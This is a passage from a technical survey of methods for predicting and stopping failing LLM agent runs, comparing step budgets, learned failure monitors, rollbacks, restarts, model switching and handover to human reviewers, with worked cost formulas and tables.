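At the 5% setting, FailFast saves an additional 4% to 9% of the token bill compared with the step count. Whether that justifies building a monitor depends on how many runs a team expects. Wang and colleagues trained FailFast on 3,850 runs. If a team had to pay for those runs itself, an additional saving of 9% would recover the cost after about 43,000 further runs. A team that can reuse a monitor trained on another agent would recover its costs much sooner.

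One of FailFast's inputs is the fraction of the step limit already used, so the table measures what the text adds to the step count. All these results come from one benchmark and one kind of agent software.

### What the step count leaves out

Liang and colleagues also tested the step count as a score, but only for ranking runs. When they compared moments at which similar amounts had been spent, the step count's AUROC was between 0.471 and 0.528 across their four settings, while that of their own monitor, StopLoss, was between 0.561 and 0.622. So StopLoss must be using something besides run length. However, this is a harsh test of a step count, because spending rises with every step and holding it roughly constant removes most of the differences that a budget relies on. Failed runs were longer in all four settings, so a low enough step limit might have saved money there too. Their main cost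 comparison includes large models as judges but no such limit.

Step counts also share the early estimators' weakness of mostly picking out hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a predictor from the number of tokens and turns so far. On coding runs by Laguna-XS.2, it had a higher pooled AUROC than the best hidden-state probe at each of four checks in the first ten turns. Between attempts at the same task, its AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503, so bad attempts don't produce noticeably more text by turn 10 than good ones. Bad attempts could still end up longer, and whether they do matters more for a limit of 60 or 100 steps.

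When the group replayed recorded runs under a shared token budget, aborting on predictions did not beat plain rotation through the tasks, and limiting the number of turns worked no better than aborting on predictions. With 2 million tokens on SWE-rebench, rotation with a turn limit solved 15.7 tasks, while a policy that favoured tasks likely to be solvable and to need few tokens solved 37.9. Adding a turn limit to that policy reduced the number solved. These results are compatible with the savings Wang and colleagues found, because their agents had to attempt every task.

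### Asking the agent how much more it needs

A fixed budget gives every task the same limit. In principle, the agent could set its own limit by forecasting how much more it will need. *BAGEN* tests this by recording a run and then showing the same model each prefix of it. The model must either give a range for how much more it will need or declare that it can no longer finish within the budget. The paper tests five frontier models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, SWE-bench tasks and a simulated warehouse business.

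The forecasts were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the true remaining cost was above the predicted range more often than below it. On failed runs, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Stopping at the first "impossible" still saved 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs. The overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For an agent that succeeds half the time, this would be a false-alarm rate of about 3% to 8%. The paper's own "false-abort rate" of 2.2% to 6.6% is a share of prefixes rather than runs, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

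These savings can't be compared directly with FailFast's 20.4%, which is a share of the tokens in all runs, including successful ones. The savings also don't subtract the tokens used to ask the model for a forecast at every turn. *BAGEN* counts a run that exceeds its budget as a failure, even if the agent would have solved the task a few steps later, so its agents are partly predicting whether they will hit a limit rather than whether their work is any good.

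Training improved the yes-or-no judgement much more than the cost forecast. On the puzzles, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy in judging whether a run could still finish. Its predicted ranges contained the true remaining cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Much wider ranges contained it over 90% of the time but were too vague to plan with. The ranges were right more often in some other settings, such as 78.5% of the time for costs in the warehouse. But on SWE-bench, the trained model's feasibility judgements were right only 28.9% of the time, and none of its ranges contained the true cost. So far, a coding agent's own forecast is a poor replacement for a fixed limit.

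### Telling the agent it may stop

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, tried two methods that need no training. One adds an instruction to the prompt telling the agent to exit when the task seems complete or further progress is unlikely. The other asks the same model after every step whether the run should end, yes or no. A third version ends the run only if the check suggests stopping and the agent confirms it. They tested four open models on household tasks, navigation, science experiments and games. Without these methods, an agent continued until it succeeded or reached its step limit, which was 40 on the household tasks. The table gives success rates and average steps for three of the combinations.

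| Model and environment | Neither | Exit instruction | Completion check | Check, then confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, household tasks (ALFWorld) | 76.1%, 19.0 steps | 61.2%, 13.8 steps | 70.2%, 13.4 steps | 80.6%, 17.0 steps |
| Mistral 24B, household tasks (ALFWorld) | 58.2%, 25.9 steps | 31.3%, 17.4 steps | 57.5%, 20.5 steps | 57.5%, 25.7 steps |
| Llama 3.1 8B, navigation (BabyAI) | 41.1%, 27.1 steps | 41.1%, 25.6 steps | 16.1%, 6.6 steps | 46.4%, 25.1 steps |

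On household tasks, the completion check cut Mistral 24B's steps by a fifth while barely lowering its success rate. The exit instruction nearly halved the same agent's success rate. With Llama 3.1 8B on navigation, the check ended runs after 6.6 steps on average and lost more than half of the successes. The best-looking result, 80.6% against 76.1%, is a difference of six tasks out of 134.

A team using these methods can't choose a false-alarm rate in advance. It can only reword the prompt and measure the rate again. Lu and colleagues had to write a strict and a lenient version to suit different models. An estimator and a step budget both have a threshold that the team can adjust in small increments. The savings in the table are relative to the full step limit, so they don't show whether a lower limit would have done as well.

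### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compares an adaptive stopping rule with lower fixed limits. One model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises it, for up to six rounds. After each round, a small program converts the draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures the distance from the previous draft. The loop ends when this distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

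On 60 questions that each required several documents, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But always stopping after three rounds used 53% fewer, also with no detectable loss. Stopping after the first draft used 86% fewer and gave the highest average quality of any practical rule. A version that also had a model grade every draft used 129% more tokens than the six rounds.

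The answers were short, so revision had little to improve, and longer writing or bug fixes might benefit more from extra rounds. But the result shows that an adaptive rule can look good just because the default limit is too high. Anyone testing a learned trigger should compare it with the best fixed limit they can find, as Wang and colleagues did, and not only with the default.

### A ceiling that holds when the estimator is wrong

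Only a budget puts a firm upper bound on spending. If a company starts 10,000 runs with a limit of $5 each, it will spend at most $50,000, plus whatever the last model call in each run adds beyond the limit. A learned trigger sets no such bound, because an agent can go on indefinitely while its score stays on the safe side of the threshold. StopLoss stopped none of Sonnet's runs on Verified, so only a fixed limit would have ended a run stuck in an endless loop. Shrivastava's proof that the writing loop always ends relies entirely on the limit on rounds, which applies regardless of the other signals.

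A limit has to apply directly to the quantity it is meant to bound. A step limit doesn't determine the bill, because later steps cost more, and it doesn't help if a single command hangs for hours. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) therefore gave one of its agents several limits: 120 commands, $5, 40 minutes in total and two minutes per command. Agents differ in which limit they reach first. In *CodeClash* (2025), where models compete by editing programs, the limits were 30 turns and $1 per round. The models almost never reached the dollar limit, but some often used up their turns.

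The experiments on learned triggers had such ceilings too. Wang and colleagues limited every run to 100 steps. Liang and colleagues set limits of 100 turns, two hours, and $9 or $26 depending on the agent. The $9 limit applied to GPT-5.6 Luna, whose runs on Verified cost 6.7 cents on average, so it served to contain accidents rather than to save money. None of these experiments tested a learned trigger without a fixed limit, so the published savings show only what a trigger adds to one.

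A team can combine a fixed step budget with a learned trigger by stopping the run at step B or at the estimator's first alarm, whichever comes first. The budget can be loose because most of the savings come from the estimator. False alarms from the two add up, as they do across repeated checks, so the team should calibrate them together, counting a past successful run as lost if either one would have stopped it.

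A team with no estimator can set the step budget from successful runs alone. If it sets the limit to the length of the longest of 59 independent successes, the sample-size rule for calibration gives 95% confidence that the limit will keep at least 95% of future successes, as long as the tasks stay similar. Those 59 runs must be collected under a generous limit, because a tight one would stop slow runs before they succeed.

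Telling an agent its budget can also change what it does. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* added a count of the commands used to every message the agent received, because without it agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. *CodeClash* also showed its agents how many turns and how much money they had used. A replay can't capture this effect. When Wang and colleagues replayed their runs with a lower step limit, they counted every agent still working at that limit as stopped. An agent that knew about the lower limit might have submitted its fix just before reaching it, so a visible budget could lose fewer successes than the step-count results suggest.

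## What should the system do after an alarm: abort, warn, restart or switch models?

Stopping a run with a step budget or an abort trigger can save money, but it can't turn a failure into a success. After an alarm, the system can instead undo the agent's last action, warn the agent, restart the task or switch to a stronger model. These responses can rescue a failing run, but each can also ruin one that was going well.

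### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measure both effects by running the same tasks with and without the response. They use three rates. The failure rate p is the share of tasks that fail without the response. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes with it, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that become failures. The success rate then changes by

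p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if

p > d / (r + d).

Suppose a response to an alarm rescues 20% of the runs that would have failed and ruins 10% of those that would have succeeded. Responding then raises the expected number of successes only when the chance of failure is above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 33%. If the system responds on all of 100 tasks, an agent that would have failed 50 of them gains ten successes and loses five, while an agent that would have failed 20 gains four and loses eight.

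A plain abort rescues nothing, so r is 0, the threshold is 100%, and no failure rate can exceed it.

The condition amounts to requiring more recoveries than disruptions, which a team could also check by comparing the two success rates. It is mainly useful for explaining why the same response can help on hard tasks and do harm on easy ones.

### Rollbacks and warnings

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic that predicts failure from an agent's steps. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the critic put the chance of failure above 0.6, the software either rolled back the agent's latest action and let it try again, or left the action in place, warned the agent that it might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. Each run allowed 15 actions and three interventions.

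The group tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several documents), GAIA (assistant tasks that need web browsing and other tools) and ALFWorld (household tasks). The table gives the success rate without the critic, then the range across four versions with it (rollback or warning, each with and without calibrated probabilities).

| Agent's model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
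|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0%, then 49.7–54.7% | 18.9%, then 8.9–14.5% | 5.8%, then 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, then 66.7–70.3% | 34.4%, then 23.3–31.1% | 14.7%, then 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, then 34.7–38.5% | 46.7%, then 12.2–16.7% | 16.1%, then 15.3–16.6% |

No intervention helped on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25 to 35 percentage points. The only clear gain was 2.8 percentage points for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, where 94% of runs failed without the critic.

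In every disrupted run that the group analysed, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Without the critic, Qwen3-8B answered "Gweilo" straight away. With it, three alarms made the agent reconsider, and it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. For other agents, repeated rollbacks used up the steps they needed to reach an answer. On HotPotQA, this raised the share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended without an answer from 3.3% to 46.1%.

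The critic's AUROC does not show how often it raised false alarms. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs with Qwen3-8B, 78 had at least three interventions, although only 42 tasks failed without the critic. At least 36 of the 58 tasks that succeeded without the critic (62%) therefore had false alarms. The interventions turned 11 of those 58 successes into failures (d = 19%) and 7 of the 42 failures into successes (r = 17%). The resulting threshold is 53%, above the failure rate of 42%.

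Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because an agent often gets a different result on a second attempt. Choosing the better of two ordinary runs would have raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 57% to 68%, so about 11 tasks in 100 go from failure to success on a plain rerun, and about as many must go from success to failure. But random variation can't explain MiniMax-M2.1's losses.

Reducing the critic's calibration error by 44% for Qwen3-8B and 58% for GLM-4.7 did not make the intervention helpful. Neither agent did better with the critic than without it on HotPotQA or GAIA. Changing the threshold didn't help either. At six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, Qwen3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA was between 43% and 54%, below the 57% it reached without the critic.

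Rolling back at random moments, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent rather than from choosing the wrong moment. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such studies, recommends this kind of comparison, which varies when the system acts but keeps the action the same. Even a perfect critic, which rolled back only runs that would fail, would have added just 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA.

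### A pilot on 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the rates before deployment because they vary so much between agents. A team runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the response, estimates p, r and d, and turns the response on only if p exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

In the paper's pilot, with Qwen3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. The response rescued 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes. At those rates, it raises the success rate only if the agent fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of the time. The agent's 89% failure rate was above that threshold, and the expected gain was about 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, all four versions improved the success rate, but only by 1.1 to 2.8 points.

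A 50-task pilot is too small to decide close cases. If each task was run three times, as in the full test, the estimate of d is based on only 16 successes. If the true recovery rate were 7% instead of 12%, the threshold would rise to 89% and the predicted gain would disappear. But 50 tasks are enough to detect a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's, which is probably the better reason to run a pilot.

### What a useful warning contains

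The warning in these experiments told the agent that something might be wrong but not what. *RIPPLE* (2026) tested how much this matters for coding agents by restarting the same run from the same point with different critiques and measuring whether the agent recovered within eight turns. A critique that diagnosed the problem and suggested a direction raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points compared with no critique. A generic critique of the same length and style raised it by 2.2 points, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2 points. A success estimator outputs only a score, so on its own it can only prompt a generic critique.

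Adding an explanation to the alarm can lower an agent's success rate. When Vasudev and colleagues had each agent's own model explain the alarm, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotPotQA fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Qwen3-8B's rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but was still below its rate without the critic.

A stronger model can write the advice instead. Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM, in which Claude Sonnet 4 reviews a coding run and sends the agent guidance. This guidance raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%, though both differences were at the edge of statistical significance. They suggest that intrusive advice disrupts the reasoning of more capable agents.

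Recovery is also easier when the failure leaves an error message, though many failed bug fixes produce none. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without software that returned errors to them and allowed up to three retries. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the software rescued 24.2% of Qwen3.5-9B's failures that had a visible error and 1.5% of those that did not. The gap was much smaller on spreadsheet tasks, at 21.5% against 17.4%. On those tasks, the agent repaired about two-thirds of the errors it responded to, but only a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook.

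A warning may also interrupt an agent that is about to correct itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by web and computer-use agents and found that the agents fixed 725 of them without help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar at step 4, noticed the mistake at step 5 and was back on the airline's site by step 8. Agents fixed 55% of the errors in the computer-use tasks but only 33% in the web tasks. But in *RIPPLE*'s test, delaying the critique reduced the recovery rate by 16.9 points.

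### Estimating the effect of the response

A low chance of success is not enough reason to act, because the response may not improve it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, therefore estimate two chances at each check: p₀, the chance of success if the agent continues undisturbed, and p₁, the chance if the system acts now. They combine them into the score

(1 − p₀) · p₁ − λ · p₀ · (1 − p₁),

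where λ sets how heavily to weigh possible harm. If λ is 1, the score is simply p₁ − p₀. With p₀ = 0.3 and p₁ = 0.5, it is 0.20. With λ = 3 it drops to −0.10, and the system leaves the run alone.

Xiao and colleagues learned these chances by splitting each training run in two at the same point and applying the response in only one branch. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the branches could not differ by chance. They gave an ALFWorld agent outdated or missing observations, and the response was to have the agent look at its surroundings again. On 300 test runs, responding selectively raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, a gain of nine successes. The system never interrupted a run whose observations were correct.

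This is an easy case because the experimenters caused the error and the response was the obvious remedy. Real failures are more varied, but the approach still applies. A team that wants to restart or switch models could train an estimator on the results of those actions as well as on whether runs fail.

### Restarting with the old edits

In Wang and colleagues' system, an alarm from the FailFast monitor triggers RestartSmart, which starts the same model on the task again with a new step budget and none of the previous conversation. The new agent gets an unmodified copy of the project and a tool that can display, apply or remove the old edits. A note tells the agent that the earlier attempt was stopped, that its edits may be right, incomplete or wrong, and that it should reproduce the bug before trying them.

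The group leaves out the old reasoning because written summaries of the first attempt tended to make the new agent repeat the same mistakes. Keeping the edits can save work without passing on the reasoning behind them.

The comparison below is for Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% false-alarm setting, where the monitor stopped 80 runs that would have succeeded and 114 that would have failed. The counts are calculated from the published percentages. A cold restart starts over without using anything from the first attempt.

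| | No trigger | Cold restart | RestartSmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that ended in failure | – | 22 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Failing runs rescued | – | 23 of 114 | 33 of 114 |
| Success rate | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Change in tokens used | – | +18.2% | +43.8% |

RestartSmart has a recovery rate of 19.8% (33/167) and a disruption rate of 2.1% (7/333). Its threshold under the condition above is therefore about 10%, far below the agent's failure rate of 33.4%. The cold restart's threshold is 32.4%, close to the failure rate, so its recoveries and disruptions almost cancel out.

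The cold restart results also show how much task difficulty matters. A cold restart uses nothing from the first attempt, yet it succeeded much more often after false alarms (58 of 80) than after correct ones (23 of 114). Most of the runs that would have failed were on tasks where a fresh attempt is also likely to fail.

An alarm can come in the middle of a change, for example after the agent has renamed a function but before it has updated the code that calls it. The unfinished edits may look broken even if the plan was sound. RestartSmart therefore lets the old agent continue until its next edit, and then until five steps pass without another one. When it took the edits immediately instead, 15 of the 80 false alarms ended in failure, compared with 7 when it waited. At the 10% setting, waiting made almost no difference (69.8% against 69.6%). Part of the benefit may be that some agents finish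 a working fix during the wait, so the new agent only has to check and submit it.

The extra steps are one reason RestartSmart uses more tokens than a cold restart. A tighter 10% setting adds fewer tokens (30.3%) and raises the success rate to 69.8%. The largest gains for two other agents were 4.0 points (Qwen3.5-9B) and 3.0 points (Gemma4-31B). For these two, the advantage over a cold restart was too small to rule out chance. Wang and colleagues also don't test whether using 43.8% more tokens in another way, such as running a stronger model, would have helped more.

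### Switching to a stronger model

*Atropos* (Kim and Yoo, 2026) switches models in the middle of a task. A cheap model makes five or ten attempts in parallel, and the system merges them into a graph. Each distinct tool call is a node, and each link is weighted by how often one call follows another. Halfway through the attempts, a neural network uses the graph to predict whether they will fail as a group. If it predicts failure, a stronger model receives the full history of the unfinished attempts and continues them.

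The table shows how many bugs each approach handled correctly and at what cost. The first two agents only had to locate the faulty code, while RepairAgent had to fix it. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the expected result of spending the same money without a predictor, by sending a random share of the bugs straight to the stronger model.

| Agent | Cheap model only | Switch midway | Strong model only | Random split, same cost |
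|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFL | 120 for $3 | 171 for $69 | 230 for $289 | about 146 |
| AutoCodeRover | 111 for $130 | 160 for $442 | 206 for $531 | about 185 |
| RepairAgent | 117 for $323 | 146 for $1,617 | 185 for $2,498 (estimated) | about 157 |

With AutoFL, switching models midway kept 74% of the strong model's successes at 24% of its cost. For the other two agents, switching midway did worse than a random split. Kim and Yoo explain that with AutoCodeRover the strong model often needs only a few steps, so the cheap model's half of the work mostly adds cost. The models are old (the strong ones were GPT-4 and GPT-4o), so the dollar figures are a poor guide to current prices.

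*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) decides much earlier and doesn't pass on the history. A cheap model works on a bug for one to four turns. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters then reads those turns and predicts the cheap model's chance of success. If that chance is below a threshold, a stronger model starts again from the original bug report. Son and colleagues chose to restart because strong models that read a weaker model's reasoning tend to repeat its mistakes, and because learning when to continue instead would require many expensive runs.

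Discarding the early turns costs little here. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini solved 55.6% of the tasks at 3 cents each and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 62.4% at 5 cents, while the strong model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 70.4% at 78 cents.

To measure the savings, the group plots the success rate against the cost for every threshold, scaling both so that the cheap model is at 0 and the strong one is at 1. The area under this curve is 0.5 when tasks are split randomly between the models, and a larger area means more successes for the same money. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the area was 0.780 when the router decided after two turns and 0.627 when it used only the bug report. With GPT-5 mini, the areas were 0.703 and 0.549, respectively.

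However, the early turns did not improve the prediction of failure. Its AUROC was about 0.60 after two turns and 0.61 to 0.62 from the bug report alone. Perhaps the early turns show where the stronger model would help, but the test had only 100 tasks, so the gain could also be partly luck. On a second set of tasks, from other software projects, reading GPT-5 mini's early turns made the routing worse.

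Whether to switch depends on both models' chances. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for this: switch when the current model's chance of success is below

q − γ/L + (T − t) · κ/L.

Here q is the stronger model's chance of success, γ is the cost of switching, L is the loss from a failure, and (T − t) · κ is the cost of finishing with the current model. Suppose q is 80%, a failure costs $20, switching costs $1 and finishing costs 20 cents. The threshold is 0.80 − 0.05 + 0.01, or 76%, so a run with a 60% chance of success should switch models. On a harder task, where the stronger model would succeed only 30% of the time, the threshold drops to 26%.

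Most systems that switch to a stronger model estimate only the weaker model's chance of success. *LEASH* (2026), a switching method for computer-use agents, acknowledges this limitation and notes that both models may struggle on the same task. The problem is serious if estimators mainly recognise hard tasks, because they will then raise alarms on tasks where the stronger model is also less likely to succeed.

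Jin and colleagues ran nearly 900,000 trials across nine benchmarks and found that neither a router that chose a model for each task nor a rule that switched models after signs of failure beat a simple fixed choice. When they tested the models on 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark and used the better choice for the whole benchmark, they got higsuccess at lower cost than by always using the stronger model. A team whose tasks are all of one kind should probably try this before building a trigger that switches models.

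### What a false alarm does to a good run

An estimator's false-alarm rate doesn't show how many successes a team will lose, because some responses let most of the affected runs succeed anyway.

| Response | What happens to a run that was going well | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | It ends | All of those stopped |
| Warning or rollback (Vasudev and colleagues) | It continues after one or more interruptions | 11 of 58 would-be successes in one HotPotQA test |
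| Cold restart (Wang and colleagues) | The same model begins again | 22 of 80 false alarms |
| Restart with old edits (Wang and colleagues) | The same model begins again and can reuse the work | 7 of 80 false alarms |
| Switch midway (Kim and Yoo) | A stronger model continues it | A negligible share |
| Restart on a stronger model (Son and colleagues) | A stronger model begins again | Not reported |

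The best threshold therefore depends on what the system does after an alarm. With RestartSmart, FailFast's 25% setting loses 7 successes and rescues 33 failures, while a plain abort at the 5% setting loses 16 successes. The looser 25% setting is therefore better if the token budget allows it.

Restarting works this well partly because a coding agent can always get a fresh copy of the project. If an agent has already cancelled a customer's booking, neither a restart nor a rollback can undo the cancellation. A stronger model or a person taking over then has to continue from the state the agent left behind.

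## When should the agent hand the task to a person?

The earlier cost rule compared only continuing and stopping. Handover, which passes the task and its current state to a person, is a third option with its own value. A person can often finish a task that the agent can't, but a person's time usually costs far more than an agent's tokens, and the person may fail too.

As before, a success is worth V, a bad result does harm L, p is the agent's chance of success and c is the cost of finishing the run. Let q be the person's chance of success from the state the agent left. The person's work on the task costs w, and a is the extra cost of taking over, such as reading what the agent did and undoing half-finished edits. On average, the three options are worth

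continue: pV − (1 − p)L − c

stop: 0

hand over: qV − (1 − q)L − w − a.

The system should choose the largest. (If stopping does damage D, stopping is worth −D.) Handover beats stopping when

q > (L + w + a) / (V + L),

and it beats continuing when

q − p > (w + a − c) / (V + L).

Suppose a working fix is worth $300, a bad one does $100 of harm, and finishing the run costs $1. A developer's work on the bug costs $80, plus $20 for catching up on the agent's work. Handing over the bug then makes sense only if the developer's chance of success is above 50% and at least about 25 percentage points higher than the agent's.

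| Bug | Agent's chance | Developer's chance | Continue | Stop | Hand over | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | −$21 | $0 | $160 | Hand over |
| B | 20% | 30% | −$21 | $0 | −$80 | Stop |
| C | 60% | 70% | $139 | $0 | $80 | Continue |

A success estimator gives bugs A and B the same score, so a trigger that uses only this score would send both to the developer and lose an average of $80 on bug B. If a fix were worth only $20, as in the earlier examples, handover would always lose money, because the developer's time alone costs $80.

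### Learning to defer

In machine learning, this problem is called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system that either classifies an input itself or passes it to an expert. If the only aim is to make as few errors as possible, the best policy defers when

max_y Pr(y | x) ≤ Pr(expert is right | x),

where the left side is the chance that the system's best guess is right. A reject rule like Chow's needs only that left side, because it charges the same price for every rejection. If the price is 0.3 of an error, it rejects every input on which the system is less than 70% confident. That includes an input on which the system has a 60% chance and the expert only 40%, which the deferral rule would keep. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a cost of asking that varies from input to input.

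Their method adds one more output, "defer", to the classifier's list of classes. The training loss for each example is

−log P(correct class) − [expert was right] · log P(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, the system simply learns the correct class. When the expert was right, training also raises the probability of deferring. If the best class has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has 80%, the ideal outputs are 0.6/1.8 = 0.33 for that class and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for deferral, so the system defers.

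Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier specialise. In one constructed example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and no straight line can separate the classes in that group. A linear classifier trained alone has to fit both groups, and it fits neither. With joint training, the larger group can go to the expert, so the classifier only has to fit the smaller one.

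This method needs a record of what the expert decided on each training input. For an image, that record is one label, but for an agent's run, a person would have to finish the task from the point of the alarm, which could take an hour of paid work per example.

Collecting labels from the model alone is much cheaper, but these labels leave out the person's chance of success. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it before they attempt an answer. For mathematics, the label is "solve" if at least one of the model's five attempts was right and "delegate" otherwise. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score on this choice from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1.0 is perfect. But a problem that nobody can solve also gets the label "delegate", so the model learns only about its own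 chance of success, p, and not about the person's, q.

If a low score mostly means that the task is hard, as the within-task results suggest, q may often be low as well. But q can still be high when the score is low. For example, a missing password may make a task impossible for the agent but trivial for its owner.

### Asking about one step

Suppose a robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter. It may be able to pick up either one, but the instruction doesn't specify which bowl the person means. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for such cases.

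In KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which of the five lettered options is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

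The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, which uses past cases to control how often a set of options contains the right one. The group labelled the right option in 400 scenarios and recorded that option's score. For an 85% target, the basic method sets the cut-off so that 341 of the 400 right options score at or above it. The group uses a slightly stricter version, whose guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of 400 scenarios that could have been drawn. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot asks because both are above the cut-off. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl is above it, so the robot picks that one up.

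If the person always chooses correctly, the plan can fail only when the right option is missing from the set. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest score the right option received at any step, much as Liang and colleagues used each successful run's worst score.

In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, the target success rate was 75%. The robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, the robot asked for help on 67% of tasks and completed 76%, compared with 51% without help. Its plan was right 87% of the time, just above the 85% target. The guarantee depends on the robot carrying out its plan correctly, and the other failures happened at that stage. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters, the plans were still right 87%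 of the time, but the system asked for help on 86% of tasks. Poor scores therefore took more of the person's attention without lowering the success rate.

A person can answer a question like KnowNo's in seconds, and the robot keeps the task. The person is also very likely to answer correctly, because the question is about what they want. In the bug-fixing example, a question that costs $1 of someone's time is worth asking if the answer raises the chance of success by more than a quarter of a percentage point, whereas a handover needed a gain of about 25 points.

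Ambiguity and predicted failure can also occur separately. A coding agent that sees one obvious next step at every point would never ask for help under KnowNo's rule, even if it were editing the wrong file. A booking agent may be certain to complete a booking but still need to ask which of two dates the user meant.

### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, treat an agent and its human reviewers as one system and ask whether the system is reliable enough to use. Its reliability is

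R = A · s_A + (1 − A) · s_H,

where A is the share of results that the system accepts without review, s_A is the success rate among them, and s_H is the reviewers' success rate on the rest.

One study tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the agent searches a patient's records to decide whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage. Answers below a confidence threshold go to a clinician. This handoff happens after the run ends, so it saves no tokens, but the clinician receives a complete report instead of half-finished work.

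The required reliability was 76%. On half of the cases, the group chose the threshold that needed the fewest reviews while reaching 81%, which left a margin of five points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its reliability was at least 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of thresholds chosen with the margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. The table shows five of the agents.

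| Agent's model | Right without review | Sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer success that still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

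Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews. Its stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.601 compared with 0.681 for Sonnet 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold between those values met the target, so every case went to review. GLM-5.2 was one of the most accurate of the 16 agents but the only one that failed to qualify, because its threshold sent too few cases to review.

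Chatrath and colleagues assume that reviewers get 90% of these cases right, but no clinician reviewed any of them. The last column shows how far that figure could fall before the system misses its target. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it could fall by one point. The agent was least confident about the cases sent to review, so they may be hard for clinicians too. Sonnet 5's accepted answers were right about 84% of the time. If clinicians got 70% of the remaining cases right, the system's reliability would be about 80%. If they got 50% right, it would be about 74%, which is below the target.

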